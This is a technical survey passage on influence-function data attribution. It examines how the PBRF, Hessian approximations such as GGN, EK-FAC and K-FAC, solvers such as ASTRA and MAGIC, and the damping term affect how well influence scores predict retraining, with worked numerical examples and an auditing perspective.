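Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, which people had assumed they estimated. They also conclude that the PBRF serves most of the original purposes. Whether the PBRF is enough for an auditor depends on what the auditor wants to know.

An estimate of the PBRF is probably enough for deciding which training data to read first, because a person then checks each item. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset, and found that checking emails in order of influence corrected the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first. In a second demonstration, they took hospital data on 20,000 patients and removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many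 children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children had influence scores 30 to 40 times larger than those of any other patient. The model's coefficients did not make this cause apparent, since 14 other features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. Both demonstrations used logistic regression, where the PBRF and real retraining nearly coincide, so they cannot show that the PBRF is an adequate substitute for retraining in a deep network.

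Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to check whether the examples with high influence scores had properties relevant to the output. On average they did, but some lacked the grammatical feature or fact in question, and the proportion varied between settings. An auditor should therefore expect the high-scoring documents to be useful overall but to include some irrelevant ones.

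The causal claim that a model would not have produced a harmful output without a certain document is about training from scratch. The PBRF instead holds the model's predictions on all its training data near their current values, which excludes any wider effect the document had on what the network later learned. The relevant figure for such a claim is therefore the correlation of 0.09 for ResNet-20, not 0.81. Averaging over many runs might reveal a real effect, but that effect would describe the training process rather than the particular model under audit. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets its scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

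Low scores are even weaker evidence. If a dataset contains a hundred near-copies of a harmful text, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so each copy can have a low score even though together they caused the behaviour. The PBRF has the same problem, because it holds the predictions on the other 99 copies in place. Adding up the scores would help only if the effects were additive, but the linearisation error grows sharply with the number of examples removed. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a subpopulation. Basu and colleagues also found that agreement with retraining was poorest for low-scoring examples.

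The PBRF suits unlearning much better than attribution. The step (G + λI)⁻¹v has the same form as the update of McKinney and colleagues, and a developer editing an existing model doesn't need to know what training from scratch would have produced. However, tests of the PBRF mostly removed a single example, whereas unlearning has to suppress a whole body of knowledge, which requires a much larger change to the weights.

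## Which simplification of the Hessian costs the most accuracy

K-FAC simplifies the Hessian in several steps, and each can reduce the accuracy of influence scores by a different amount. In experiments on small networks, closer approximations to the Hessian usually predicted the results of retraining better. But the step that caused the largest distortion often reduced predictive accuracy less than a step that barely changed the matrix. Which step reduces accuracy most depends on the network's depth and training time.

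### Measuring the cost of each step

Hong and colleagues compared five matrices on the same networks: the exact Hessian, the GGN, the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Each matrix simplifies the one before it, so comparing neighbours shows how much accuracy each simplification loses. The networks classify 1,797 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits and use tanh, a smooth activation function. In a ReLU network, the residual R that the GGN drops would be zero within each layer, so tanh is a harder test of replacing the exact Hessian with the GGN. The deepest networks have only about 3,000 parameters, few enough to invert the exact Hessian.

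Hong and colleagues judged the scores by their LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses across random subsets of the training data. For each setting, they drew 100 subsets, each containing half the training images, and trained 50 networks on each subset. They averaged the measured losses over the 50 networks, which reduces the random variation between runs by a factor of about seven (√50).

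To measure the error in each matrix, Ĥ, they checked how far multiplying by the exact Hessian undoes the approximate inverse:

error = average over training gradients v of ‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

A perfect inverse gives an error of zero, but the error can be large even when the scores rank examples correctly. If Ĥ is a third of H in every direction, HĤ⁻¹v equals 3v and the error is (3 − 1)² = 4. Every influence score is then three times too large, but the LDS does not change. If Ĥ is instead three times H, the error is only (1/3 − 1)² ≈ 0.44. Underestimating curvature therefore gives a much larger error than overestimating it by the same factor.

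Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse rather than damping, because damping would have altered some of the matrices more than others and biased the comparison. The pseudo-inverse replaces each eigenvalue σ with 1/σ if its absolute value exceeds 10⁻⁴ and with zero otherwise. An eigenvalue of 0.00011 becomes about 9,100, while one of 0.00009 becomes 0, so a small error in an eigenvalue near the threshold can change a direction's multiplier from one of the largest to zero. They did not try other thresholds, so nobody knows how much their results depend on this one.

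### How the costs change during training

The table covers networks with eight layers of 16 units after three lengths of training. The error columns show each simplification's percentage share of the total rise in error from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, and the LDS columns show its share of the total fall in LDS.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
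|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

Each column adds up to 100, apart from rounding. The 71.6 is a percentage of the gap in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. Hong and colleagues describe it in one place as percentage points, which would mean that the LDS itself fell by 0.716. The five matrices' scores get closer together during training, so the gap shrinks, and a loss of 47 per cent at 1,000 epochs may be smaller in absolute terms than a loss of 26 per cent at 100.

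After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN caused most of the loss in LDS but hardly any of the error. The network was still making large mistakes then, and R, the part of the Hessian that the GGN leaves out, grows with those mistakes. Hong and colleagues confirmed that the size of R relative to the Hessian fell sharply over training. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused most of the error but less than a fifth of the loss in LDS. One likely reason is that K-FAC gets the scale of the curvature wrong, which greatly increases the error but has less effect on a rank correlation such as LDS.

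The GGN is the correct matrix for the PBRF, but the exact Hessian scored better on LDS, which compares predictions with real retraining. For an auditor who wants to predict the effect of retraining, the GGN is therefore most concerning when a model stopped training early.

Two figures in the table fit the general pattern less well. At 10 epochs, moving from the block-diagonal GGN to the coarser EK-FAC slightly improved the LDS. This may be noise, since Hong and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals are wide for short training and deep networks. At 1,000 epochs, the same step accounts for the largest share of the error, so the eigenvectors that EK-FAC shares with K-FAC contribute more error than K-FAC's eigenvalues do.

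The abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. The paper's tables cover eight distinct settings: the three above, two shallower networks, and three wider networks with one hidden layer. Replacing EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's accounts for more than half of the error in five settings, but never for more than half of the loss in influence quality, as measured by LDS. Its highest share of that loss is 45.6 per cent, in a narrow network with one hidden layer. The largest loss in LDS comes from the block-diagonal step in three settings, the GGN in two, K-FAC's eigenvalues in two, and its eigenvectors in one.

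Depth made every approximation worse. In deeper networks, R was larger relative to the Hessian, the coupling between layers was much stronger, and K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well. Width had smaller effects, with no steady trend.

Even so, the results are a good reason to prefer EK-FAC to K-FAC. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues, which recovers 18 to 46 per cent of the lost LDS, depending on the setting. It does not fix the errors in the eigenvectors or restore the missing coupling between layers.

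### Using EK-FAC to speed up an exact calculation

Wang and colleagues found a way to remove those remaining errors without storing a larger matrix. Their algorithm, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC as a guide for an iterative solver. The aim is to find the vector x that satisfies (G + λI)x = q, where q is the query's gradient. The solver measures how far the current x is from satisfying the equation, then corrects it:

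x ← x − α(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − q].

Here Ĝ is the EK-FAC matrix and α is the step size. The solver computes the product with G from batches of data, without storing G. When x is correct, the bracket is zero on average and x stops changing, whatever Ĝ is. Errors in EK-FAC therefore slow the solver down but do not change the answer it approaches. If x starts at zero and α is 1, the first step gives the usual EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve on it.

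The example matrix with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 shows why the guide helps. Without Ĝ or damping, each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by 1 − ασ. A larger α risks overshooting in the steep direction, which limits α to about 0.5. At that value, one step reduces the error in the steep direction to 5 per cent, but 60 per cent of the error in the flat direction remains after ten steps. If Ĝ has the right eigenvectors but estimates the eigenvalues as 1.5 and 0.15, each step multiplies the error in the flat direction by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1/0.15 ≈ 0.67, and only 2 per cent remains after ten steps.

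In real networks, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, and the same step size worked in every setting for which Wang and colleagues report training curves. The plain solver progressed slowly, and its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1.

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on small regression problems, digit and clothing images, CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used the same damping for both methods in each setting, so the comparison isolates the quality of the inverse. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the influence scores over several separately trained models often raised it to 0.6.

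The improvement was largest for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC needs extra assumptions, such as that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. ASTRA avoids these assumptions because it uses EK-FAC only to guide its steps.

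ASTRA still uses the GGN, so its advantage over EK-FAC measures the accuracy lost to the block-diagonal and Kronecker steps together, not the accuracy lost by replacing the Hessian with the GGN. Within that limit, this result extends Hong and colleagues' main finding to larger networks, where a more accurate inverse again gave better predictions of retraining.

ASTRA needs a few hundred extra iterations for every query. That would add a lot of computation to a study of thousands of outputs. It would be practical for an auditor who wants to explain a handful of dangerous ones, because searching the training data for influential examples already requires a gradient for every example. If ASTRA and EK-FAC then produce different top documents, the auditor has a warning that the approximation affected the result.

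### Why the flat directions matter

Wang and colleagues showed that low-curvature directions matter, using networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and a small damping of 10⁻⁴. They formed five nested sets of EK-FAC directions. The first contained only directions with eigenvalues above 10⁻¹, the second those above 10⁻², and so on down to 10⁻⁵. They then recomputed the influence scores using each set alone.

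Scores from the high-curvature directions alone had a clearly lower LDS, and adding flatter directions raised it. The solver's solution converged first in the high-curvature directions, and the LDS kept rising afterwards while the solution improved in the flatter ones.

Stopping a plain solver early is therefore risky. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.5 and ten steps, as in the example above, the extra damping is 0.2. This is about a tenth of the steep eigenvalue but twice the flat one, so it mainly suppresses the flat direction. A researcher who stops early may think λ is tiny when its effective value is much larger.

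The same finding makes Hong and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their pseudo-inverse discards the flattest directions, those with eigenvalues below 10⁻⁴, so an approximation could handle these directions badly without scoring worse in their comparison.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC in diffusion models

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) compared several Hessian approximations for tracing generated images to training data. It used a diffusion model with 38 million parameters, trained on 5,000 pictures of cars and horses. EK-FAC had a higher LDS than K-FAC in every configuration where the paper tested both. This advantage did not come from a larger sample, because both methods used the same number of random samples and EK-FAC had to divide its samples between estimating eigenvectors and estimating eigenvalues.

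They also found that the Fisher matrix did better than the empirical Fisher, as theory suggests, but the difference was fairly small. How K-FAC handles a layer that applies the same weights at many positions is a less familiar choice, but it mattered more. K-FAC can either treat each position separately or add the positions together first, and treating them separately gave noticeably better scores. For example, if an input has an activation of 1 at one position and −1 at another, treating them separately gives 1² + (−1)² = 2, while adding them first gives (1 − 1)² = 0. Transformers also share weights, across the tokens of a text, so two studies that both report using K-FAC may have used different matrices.

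Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that their results seem to favour better Hessian approximations, but they did not measure how close each matrix was to the Hessian. They also found that when they removed a random half of the training data and retrained, the loss on generated images nearly always rose, but the influence scores predicted rises and falls about equally often and exaggerated the size of the changes. Ranking tests like LDS can miss such errors, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.

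A higher LDS did not always mean a more correct calculation either. One of the predicted quantities was a bound on the probability that the model generates a given image. In theory, the formula should use the gradient of this bound, but using the gradient of the training loss predicted changes in the bound better, for reasons that are unclear.

### Methods that do not approximate the Hessian

Unrolled differentiation avoids inverting any curvature matrix. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use it to compute exactly how a trained model's loss on one test example would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. For ordinary gradient descent, the calculation works as follows:

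1. Train the model in a way that allows the computer to recover its state at every step.
2. Start at the end with a vector Δ, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one training step. For each example in that step's batch, record −η times the inner product of its gradient with Δ, where η is the learning rate. This is the example's effect on the test loss through that step.
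4. Replace Δ with Δ − ηHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that batch's loss, so that Δ now measures sensitivity to the parameters before the step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 back to the start of training, then add up the effects recorded for each example.

The method uses Hessians only in exact products with a vector. It doesn't require inverting or damping them, or assuming that training reached a minimum.

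Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing 1 per cent of the data to test it against EK-FAC and TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, its LDS was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than random guessing.

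These scores are not directly comparable with those of Hong and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, who removed half the data and averaged over many random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so each retrained model differed from the original only in the missing examples. EK-FAC may do worse on this test partly because influence scores describe the average effect of retraining better than the effect on a single run. MAGIC removes both the errors in the curvature and the errors in the assumptions about training, so we cannot tell from its success how much of EK-FAC's failure comes from the Hessian approximation.

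An auditor, though, usually wants to know whether this particular model would have behaved differently without a certain document, which is the fixed-seed question. MAGIC predicts the answer almost perfectly when the removed set is small, and somewhat less well when it reaches 20 per cent of the data.

There are three obstacles to using it on large models. First, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Second, an outside auditor would need the training data, the code and the order of the batches. Third, training must be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight cause small changes in the derivative, and many standard training procedures are not. Starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps often solves this, but the scores then exclude all the data from those early steps.

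*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed per query. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass through training can give the scores for a weighted sum of many queries. If the queries depend on similar training data, a few well-chosen sums are enough to estimate the scores for all of them. Each sum also requires one forward pass through training to work out how much of it belongs to each query. Chen and colleagues report better results than competing ways of using the same amount of compute, on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. The method still requires passes through training, and even one would take an enormous amount of compute for a leading language model.

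*Bayesian influence functions* replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method draws many sets of parameters near the trained ones, favoring those with low loss, and measures how the loss on a training example varies together with the loss on a query. When the loss is quadratic, this covariance equals the influence score, because the random displacements δ from the trained parameters have covariance H⁻¹. To first order, a displacement changes the training example's loss by vᵀδ and the query's loss by qᵀδ, so the covariance of the two changes is qᵀH⁻¹v. In the example with two weights, the samples spread widely along the flat direction, where w₁ rises as w₂ falls, so the covariance between the weights is negative. It equals −4.74, the off-diagonal entry of the inverse.

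A penalty keeps the samples close to the trained parameters and plays the same mathematical role as damping. The method therefore avoids an approximate Hessian, but the researcher must still choose a constant.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that its sampling method gets about the same LDS as EK-FAC for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a lower one for fine-tuning Pythia-14M, a small language model. The paper attributes the lower score to the difficulty of sampling in language models. More samples do not necessarily help, because the usual guarantees that the sampler converges may not hold for neural networks.

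Wang and colleagues also used ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10, and found that ASTRA did much better than EK-FAC. If the two tests are comparable, sampling errors reduce the accuracy of Bayesian influence functions about as much as structural errors reduce that of EK-FAC. The choice between Bayesian influence functions and EK-FAC then depends mainly on speed. EK-FAC was about five times faster in the image experiments. On the largest Pythia models, sampling was about a hundred times faster for 18 queries and 400 training sequences, because most of EK-FAC's running time goes to fitting the matrix, which has to be done before any scoring.

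### From small networks to transformers

None of these experiments repeats Hong and colleagues' full comparison on a large transformer, where inverting the exact Hessian would take a very large amount of compute. Their results support the general claim that more accurate curvature improves influence scores, and Wang and colleagues' results support it for larger networks, including GPT-2. But the percentages for each step can't be assumed to hold for large language models, which differ from the digit classifiers in ways that would have opposite effects on those percentages.

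Language models have many more layers than the networks Hong and colleagues tested, and in those tests adding layers strengthened the coupling between them. Language models also have far more than ten output classes, which should weaken the coupling. They still make errors on their training data, which should make R larger. Their greater width should make R smaller, although Hong and colleagues saw no steady decline in R between 32 and 128 units.

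Tests on transformers in 2026 have compared whole methods instead of single steps. Sindlinger and colleagues used language models trained from scratch to compare K-FAC with TrackStar, a method for tracing facts to pretraining data, and with gradient similarity, which leaves out curvature. K-FAC was best at finding relevant examples for all four grammatical phenomena they studied, TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. This suggests that even rough curvature is useful in a transformer. However, they also cite earlier work on fine-tuned models in which gradient similarity often did as well as EK-FAC, so the benefit of curvature may depend on whether an audit concerns pretraining or fine-tuning.

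In large models, the exact Hessian can also be unusable for numerical reasons. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of an image-and-text model, found that the Hessian had strong negative curvature, and a standard iterative solver gave very different scores after 10, 40 and 160 iterations. The GGN removed the negative curvature, but its equations were still too hard to solve at the scale of the experiments, so the study used EK-FAC. This was a sensible choice, but it shows only that EK-FAC is stable, which doesn't guarantee that it predicts retraining well.

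Researchers often simplify further when they apply EK-FAC to language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, fits a separate EK-FAC block to each multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer it tracks and leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Its scores therefore exclude any influence a training example has through attention. Hong and colleagues' networks have no attention layers, so their results don't show how much this omission reduces accuracy.

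## How the damping term changes an attribution

The experiments so far compared curvature approximations at a fixed damping or avoided damping. Anyone who computes influence scores for a large model has to choose the damping term λ. The choice can change which training examples rank highest, and even whether an example seems to help or hurt. Testing a value of λ properly means retraining the model many times, so researchers often reuse a value from earlier work.

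### From curvature to a plain gradient comparison

Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix and σᵢ its eigenvalues. The damped influence score is a sum over these directions:

qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v = Σᵢ (qᵀuᵢ)(vᵀuᵢ) / (σᵢ + λ).

Damping by λ changes the multiplier on a direction with eigenvalue σ from 1/σ to 1/(σ + λ). This makes almost no difference when σ is much larger than λ, but when σ is much smaller, the multiplier is about 1/λ. If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all directions get nearly the same multiplier, and the score is approximately qᵀv/λ, the dot product of the two gradients divided by a constant. Dividing by a constant does not affect the ranking, so the ranking is nearly the same as if the researcher had ignored curvature.

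The example matrix, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, shows the transition. For the gradients v = (1, 0) and q = (0.5, 1) from the earlier influence example, the score is 0.75/(1.9 + λ) − 0.25/(0.1 + λ).

| λ | Multiplier, steep direction | Multiplier, flat direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 10 | −2.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 5 | −0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.91 | +0.03 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.04 |

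The steep direction makes the training example look helpful, and the flat one makes it look harmful. Since 0.75 is three times 0.25, the flat direction decides the sign only while its multiplier is more than three times the steep direction's. It is 19 times as large without damping and exactly three times as large at λ = 0.8, so the example looks helpful at any higher λ. Even a λ of 0.1 more than halves the score, because it equals the flat eigenvalue, though it is small next to the steep eigenvalue of 1.9.

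Whether a given λ is large depends on the model's eigenvalues. *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) of the GGN for five models, and used λ = 5 to illustrate its method. Dividing the trace by 5 gives an upper limit on how many eigenvalues exceed 5.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Most eigenvalues that can exceed 5 | Recommended solver steps at λ = 5 |
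|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 2,900 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 4,100 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 2,400 | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 115,000 | 2,000 |

For the language model OPT, all but about 2,400 of the 1.3 billion directions have multipliers between 0.1 and 0.2. The damped inverse therefore scales nearly every direction by a similar amount, and its main effect is to scale down a few thousand steep ones.

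Those few directions can still matter, because gradients tend to be largest where curvature is highest. Klochkov and Liu compared ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each in OPT, using plain gradient similarity and influence with λ = 5. Unrelated sentences generally looked more alike by gradient similarity than by influence, and influence was consistently higher between a sentence and its paraphrase than between unrelated sentences. They suggest that the steep directions carry grammar and other features common to most text, while flatter ones carry specific content. Twenty sentences are too few to establish that interpretation, but the result shows that even with this much damping, influence still differed from plain gradient similarity.

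### How much λ matters in tests against retraining

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of how such settings affect attribution. They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST, ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In each experiment, they varied one or two settings, kept the rest fixed, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models.

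Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. With a conjugate-gradient solver (an iterative method for linear equations), raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS of influence functions. However, by default the solver stopped after ten iterations, whether or not it had converged. Heavier damping makes the equations easier to solve, so part of the improvement may come from a more accurate solution rather than a better λ.

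The best settings also failed to transfer between models, most clearly the training epoch of the checkpoint used to compute the scores. Epoch 5 was the best choice for the MNIST network but a poor one for ResNet-9.

Damping also interacts with the number of dimensions that TRAK keeps when it compresses gradients with random projections. Keeping more dimensions preserves more information, but TRAK's developers had found that it could lower the LDS. Wang, Deng and colleagues trace this to λ, which TRAK sets to zero by default. More dimensions bring the compressed curvature matrix closer to singular, so small errors in flat directions grow large unless damping limits them. TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but once they tuned λ, more dimensions gave a better LDS.

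Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, supply a theory for this interaction. Without damping, a projection can preserve every score only if it has at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has nonzero eigenvalues. In a large network that number is typically close to the number of training examples. With damping, the number of dimensions needed depends instead on the effective dimension,

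d(λ) = Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ).

A direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one with curvature far below λ adds almost 0. For the example matrix, the effective dimension is 2 without damping, 1.45 at λ = 0.1 and 0.75 at λ = 1. Heavier damping allows stronger compression because it has already suppressed the differences between the low-curvature directions.

The guarantee only limits the error to a fraction of a quantity computed without damping, which can be much larger than the damped score. In the running example that quantity is 3.1, so a 10 per cent guarantee allows an error of 0.31, ten times the score at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues also find an error that grows as λ shrinks. Any part of a test gradient outside the directions that the training gradients cover should add nothing to the score, but after projection it can contribute. A value of λ that works at one projection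 dimension may therefore fail at another.

Other studies disagree about how sensitive scores are to the damping term λ. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes the outputs of diffusion models to groups of training data, varied λ in an existing score for these models. Agreement on the top-ranked group was 71.6 per cent at λ = 0.01, about the same at 0.001, and 29.3 per cent at 0.1.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, found much less sensitivity to damping. Their estimator adds a term for interactions between examples to the usual sum of influence scores. On small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, its rank correlation with retraining stayed nearly constant from λ = 0.005 to 0.1, and ordinary influence scores were only somewhat less stable. But when they used similar networks to select training data, they set λ to 0.5, five times the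 largest value in that test. The stability they measured may not hold there, because the inverse appears twice in the interaction term and only once in the ordinary score, so increasing λ shrinks the interaction term faster.

### Choosing λ without retraining

Wang, Deng and colleagues also propose a way to choose λ from the trained model alone. They analyze influence scores computed with the empirical Fisher matrix. Because the LDS depends on ranks and so has no useful derivative, they replace it with a Pearson correlation over all training subsets of a given size. They prove that this correlation rises for most test examples as λ increases from zero, so a little damping usually improves the scores as well as making the matrix invertible.

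The proof needs several assumptions:

- The test gradient must be spread over the eigenvectors in roughly the same proportions as the training gradients.
- The effects of retraining must satisfy technical conditions on how they relate to the training gradients.
- The smallest nonzero eigenvalue must be small enough.
- The scores must correlate positively with the effects of retraining as λ approaches zero.

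Wang, Deng and colleagues show that the last assumption holds when the test example is in the training set. It remains an assumption for new outputs, which are what auditors usually ask about. The lemma does not cover networks whose undamped scores have no positive correlation with retraining, such as several in earlier sections.

The lemma gives no upper limit for λ. For that, they derive a condition under which more damping still helps, which compares two ratios. One of them requires retraining and the other does not. The second is

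ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), where tₖ = Σᵢ σᵢ(qᵀuᵢ)²/(σᵢ + λ)ᵏ.

This ratio, ξ, lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when λ is so large that every direction has the same multiplier, and it is low when a few flat directions dominate the sums with higher powers. The rule is to compute ξ for a set of test examples at several values of λ and pick the λ whose average ξ is closest to 0.5. In the running example, ξ is 0.46 without damping, 0.5 at λ ≈ 0.04 and 0.98 at λ = 1. The rule would give λ ≈ 0.04, where the score is −1.40 and still has the correct sign.

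Wang, Deng and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked, not because the theory requires it. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since ξ changes quickly with λ in that range. They tested the rule in six settings, including logistic regression, small networks, ResNet-9 and a transformer that generates music. The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases nearly the highest possible. The rule also worked for TRAK. A simpler rule, setting λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues, did not work consistently.

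These results make the rule a better default than a λ value copied from another paper. But nobody has shown that the λ with the highest LDS is also best for identifying one decisive document. The six settings also did not include a language model.

### Damping under other names

A study can report a tiny λ, or none, and still damp heavily. As the previous section explained, stopping an iterative solver early acts like extra damping. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, give the exact effect. After T steps of size η, starting from zero, a direction's multiplier is

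[1 − (1 − η(σ + λ))ᵀ]/(σ + λ),

where the superscript T is a power. The bracket approaches 1 as T grows, provided that η is small enough for the solver to converge. For a very flat direction with little damping, the multiplier after T steps is only about ηT.

With λ = 0 and η = 0.5 on the example matrix, the sign of the score depends on the number of steps, just as it depended on λ earlier. One step gives +0.25, which is the plain gradient product times η. The score is still positive after three steps, but it reaches −0.61 after ten and −2.09 after a hundred, close to the exact −2.11.

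On a small MNIST network, Ma and Nyarko found that accuracy rose sharply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off. With their preferred step size of 0.03, stopping at 200 steps is roughly equivalent to a damping of 1/(0.03 × 200) ≈ 0.17. With their largest step size, accuracy fell slightly after very many steps, so running a solver for longer does not always help.

For LiSSA, the iterative solver common in influence work, Klochkov and Liu recommend a step size η of 1/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue and λ is the damping term. They recommend running it for about 2/(λη) steps, so the number of steps grows as λ shrinks. On Mistral, LiSSA needs about 2,000 steps with λ = 5 but would need more than a million with λ = 0.01. Researchers with limited compute therefore have a reason to use heavy damping, whether or not it gives better attributions.

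LiSSA estimates curvature from a fresh batch at each step, and it can also fail to converge if the batches are too small, even when the estimates are right on average. On ResNet-18, where the recommended batch is 100 images, LiSSA converged more slowly with batches of 10, even when ten runs were averaged. Large enough batches are easy to get for language models, because each token counts separately toward the batch size and a single passage usually contains enough tokens.

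With these settings, Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA scores with the PBRF for 25 ImageNet training images. The two agreed for some images and were both close to zero for others. For a third group, both were large but did not match, even though the correct solver settings had removed the numerical error. This mismatch probably arose because fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

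An eigenvalue threshold, such as the one Hong and colleagues used, sets the multipliers of flat directions to zero, while damping gives those directions the largest multipliers, up to 1/λ. In the example, damping of 0.2 gives a score of −0.48, while a threshold of 0.2 discards the flat direction and gives +0.39.

### Damping each K-FAC factor

K-FAC's usual damping is less obvious, because its formula contains a λ but doesn't add λI to the curvature matrix. Adding λI to K-FAC's product A ⊗ S, where A comes from a layer's inputs and S from its output gradients, means that the inverse no longer splits into two small ones. Implementations therefore often add a constant to each factor, with λ_Aλ_S = λ. Multiplying out the result gives

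(A + λ_A I) ⊗ (S + λ_S I) = A ⊗ S + λ_S(A ⊗ I) + λ_A(I ⊗ S) + λI.

Standard damping lacks the two middle terms. Suppose λ = 0.01, with λ_A = λ_S = 0.1, and consider a direction with eigenvalue 1 in A and 0.001 in S. Its curvature is the product, 0.001. Standard damping raises this to 0.011, while factored damping raises it to 1.1 × 0.101 ≈ 0.111, about ten times as high. This ratio is largest in directions with a large eigenvalue in one factor and a small one in the other.

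Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, points out that the extra terms are typically much larger than λI and finds that they account for essentially all of K-FAC's advantage as an optimiser. The experiments compared K-FAC with exact natural gradients, which multiply each gradient by the inverse of a damped Fisher matrix without factorising it. On FashionMNIST, K-FAC reached a training loss about 10 to 20 times lower. If K-FAC worked because it approximates curvature, the exact method should have done at least as well.

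Benzing tested possible explanations for why K-FAC outperformed the exact method. K-FAC averages its curvature over many batches, but it still did better when both methods used the same 1,000 images and the exact method used every possible label. It also outperformed an exact method with the same block structure, so treating layers separately did not explain the gap. When Benzing replaced factored damping with standard damping, K-FAC did no better than ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

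Benzing's explanation is that heavy factored damping makes S + λ_S I nearly proportional to the identity matrix. That leaves multiplication by (A + λ_A I)⁻¹, which depends only on the layer's inputs and not on any derivative of the loss. K-FAC with this damping is therefore nearly the same as a simpler method that changes the weights so that each neuron's output moves along its own gradient. The simpler method often trained networks faster than K-FAC, though K-FAC was slightly better in one setting, with autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input).

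The study measured training loss, tested only K-FAC, and did not directly examine influence functions. For those, the previous section found that more accurate curvature usually gave better predictions of retraining. Benzing's results still undermine one common reason for trusting K-FAC's defaults. An optimiser's settings are good if they reduce the loss quickly, but an influence score is supposed to estimate qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v, so a setting that speeds up training by departing from that formula makes the estimate worse.

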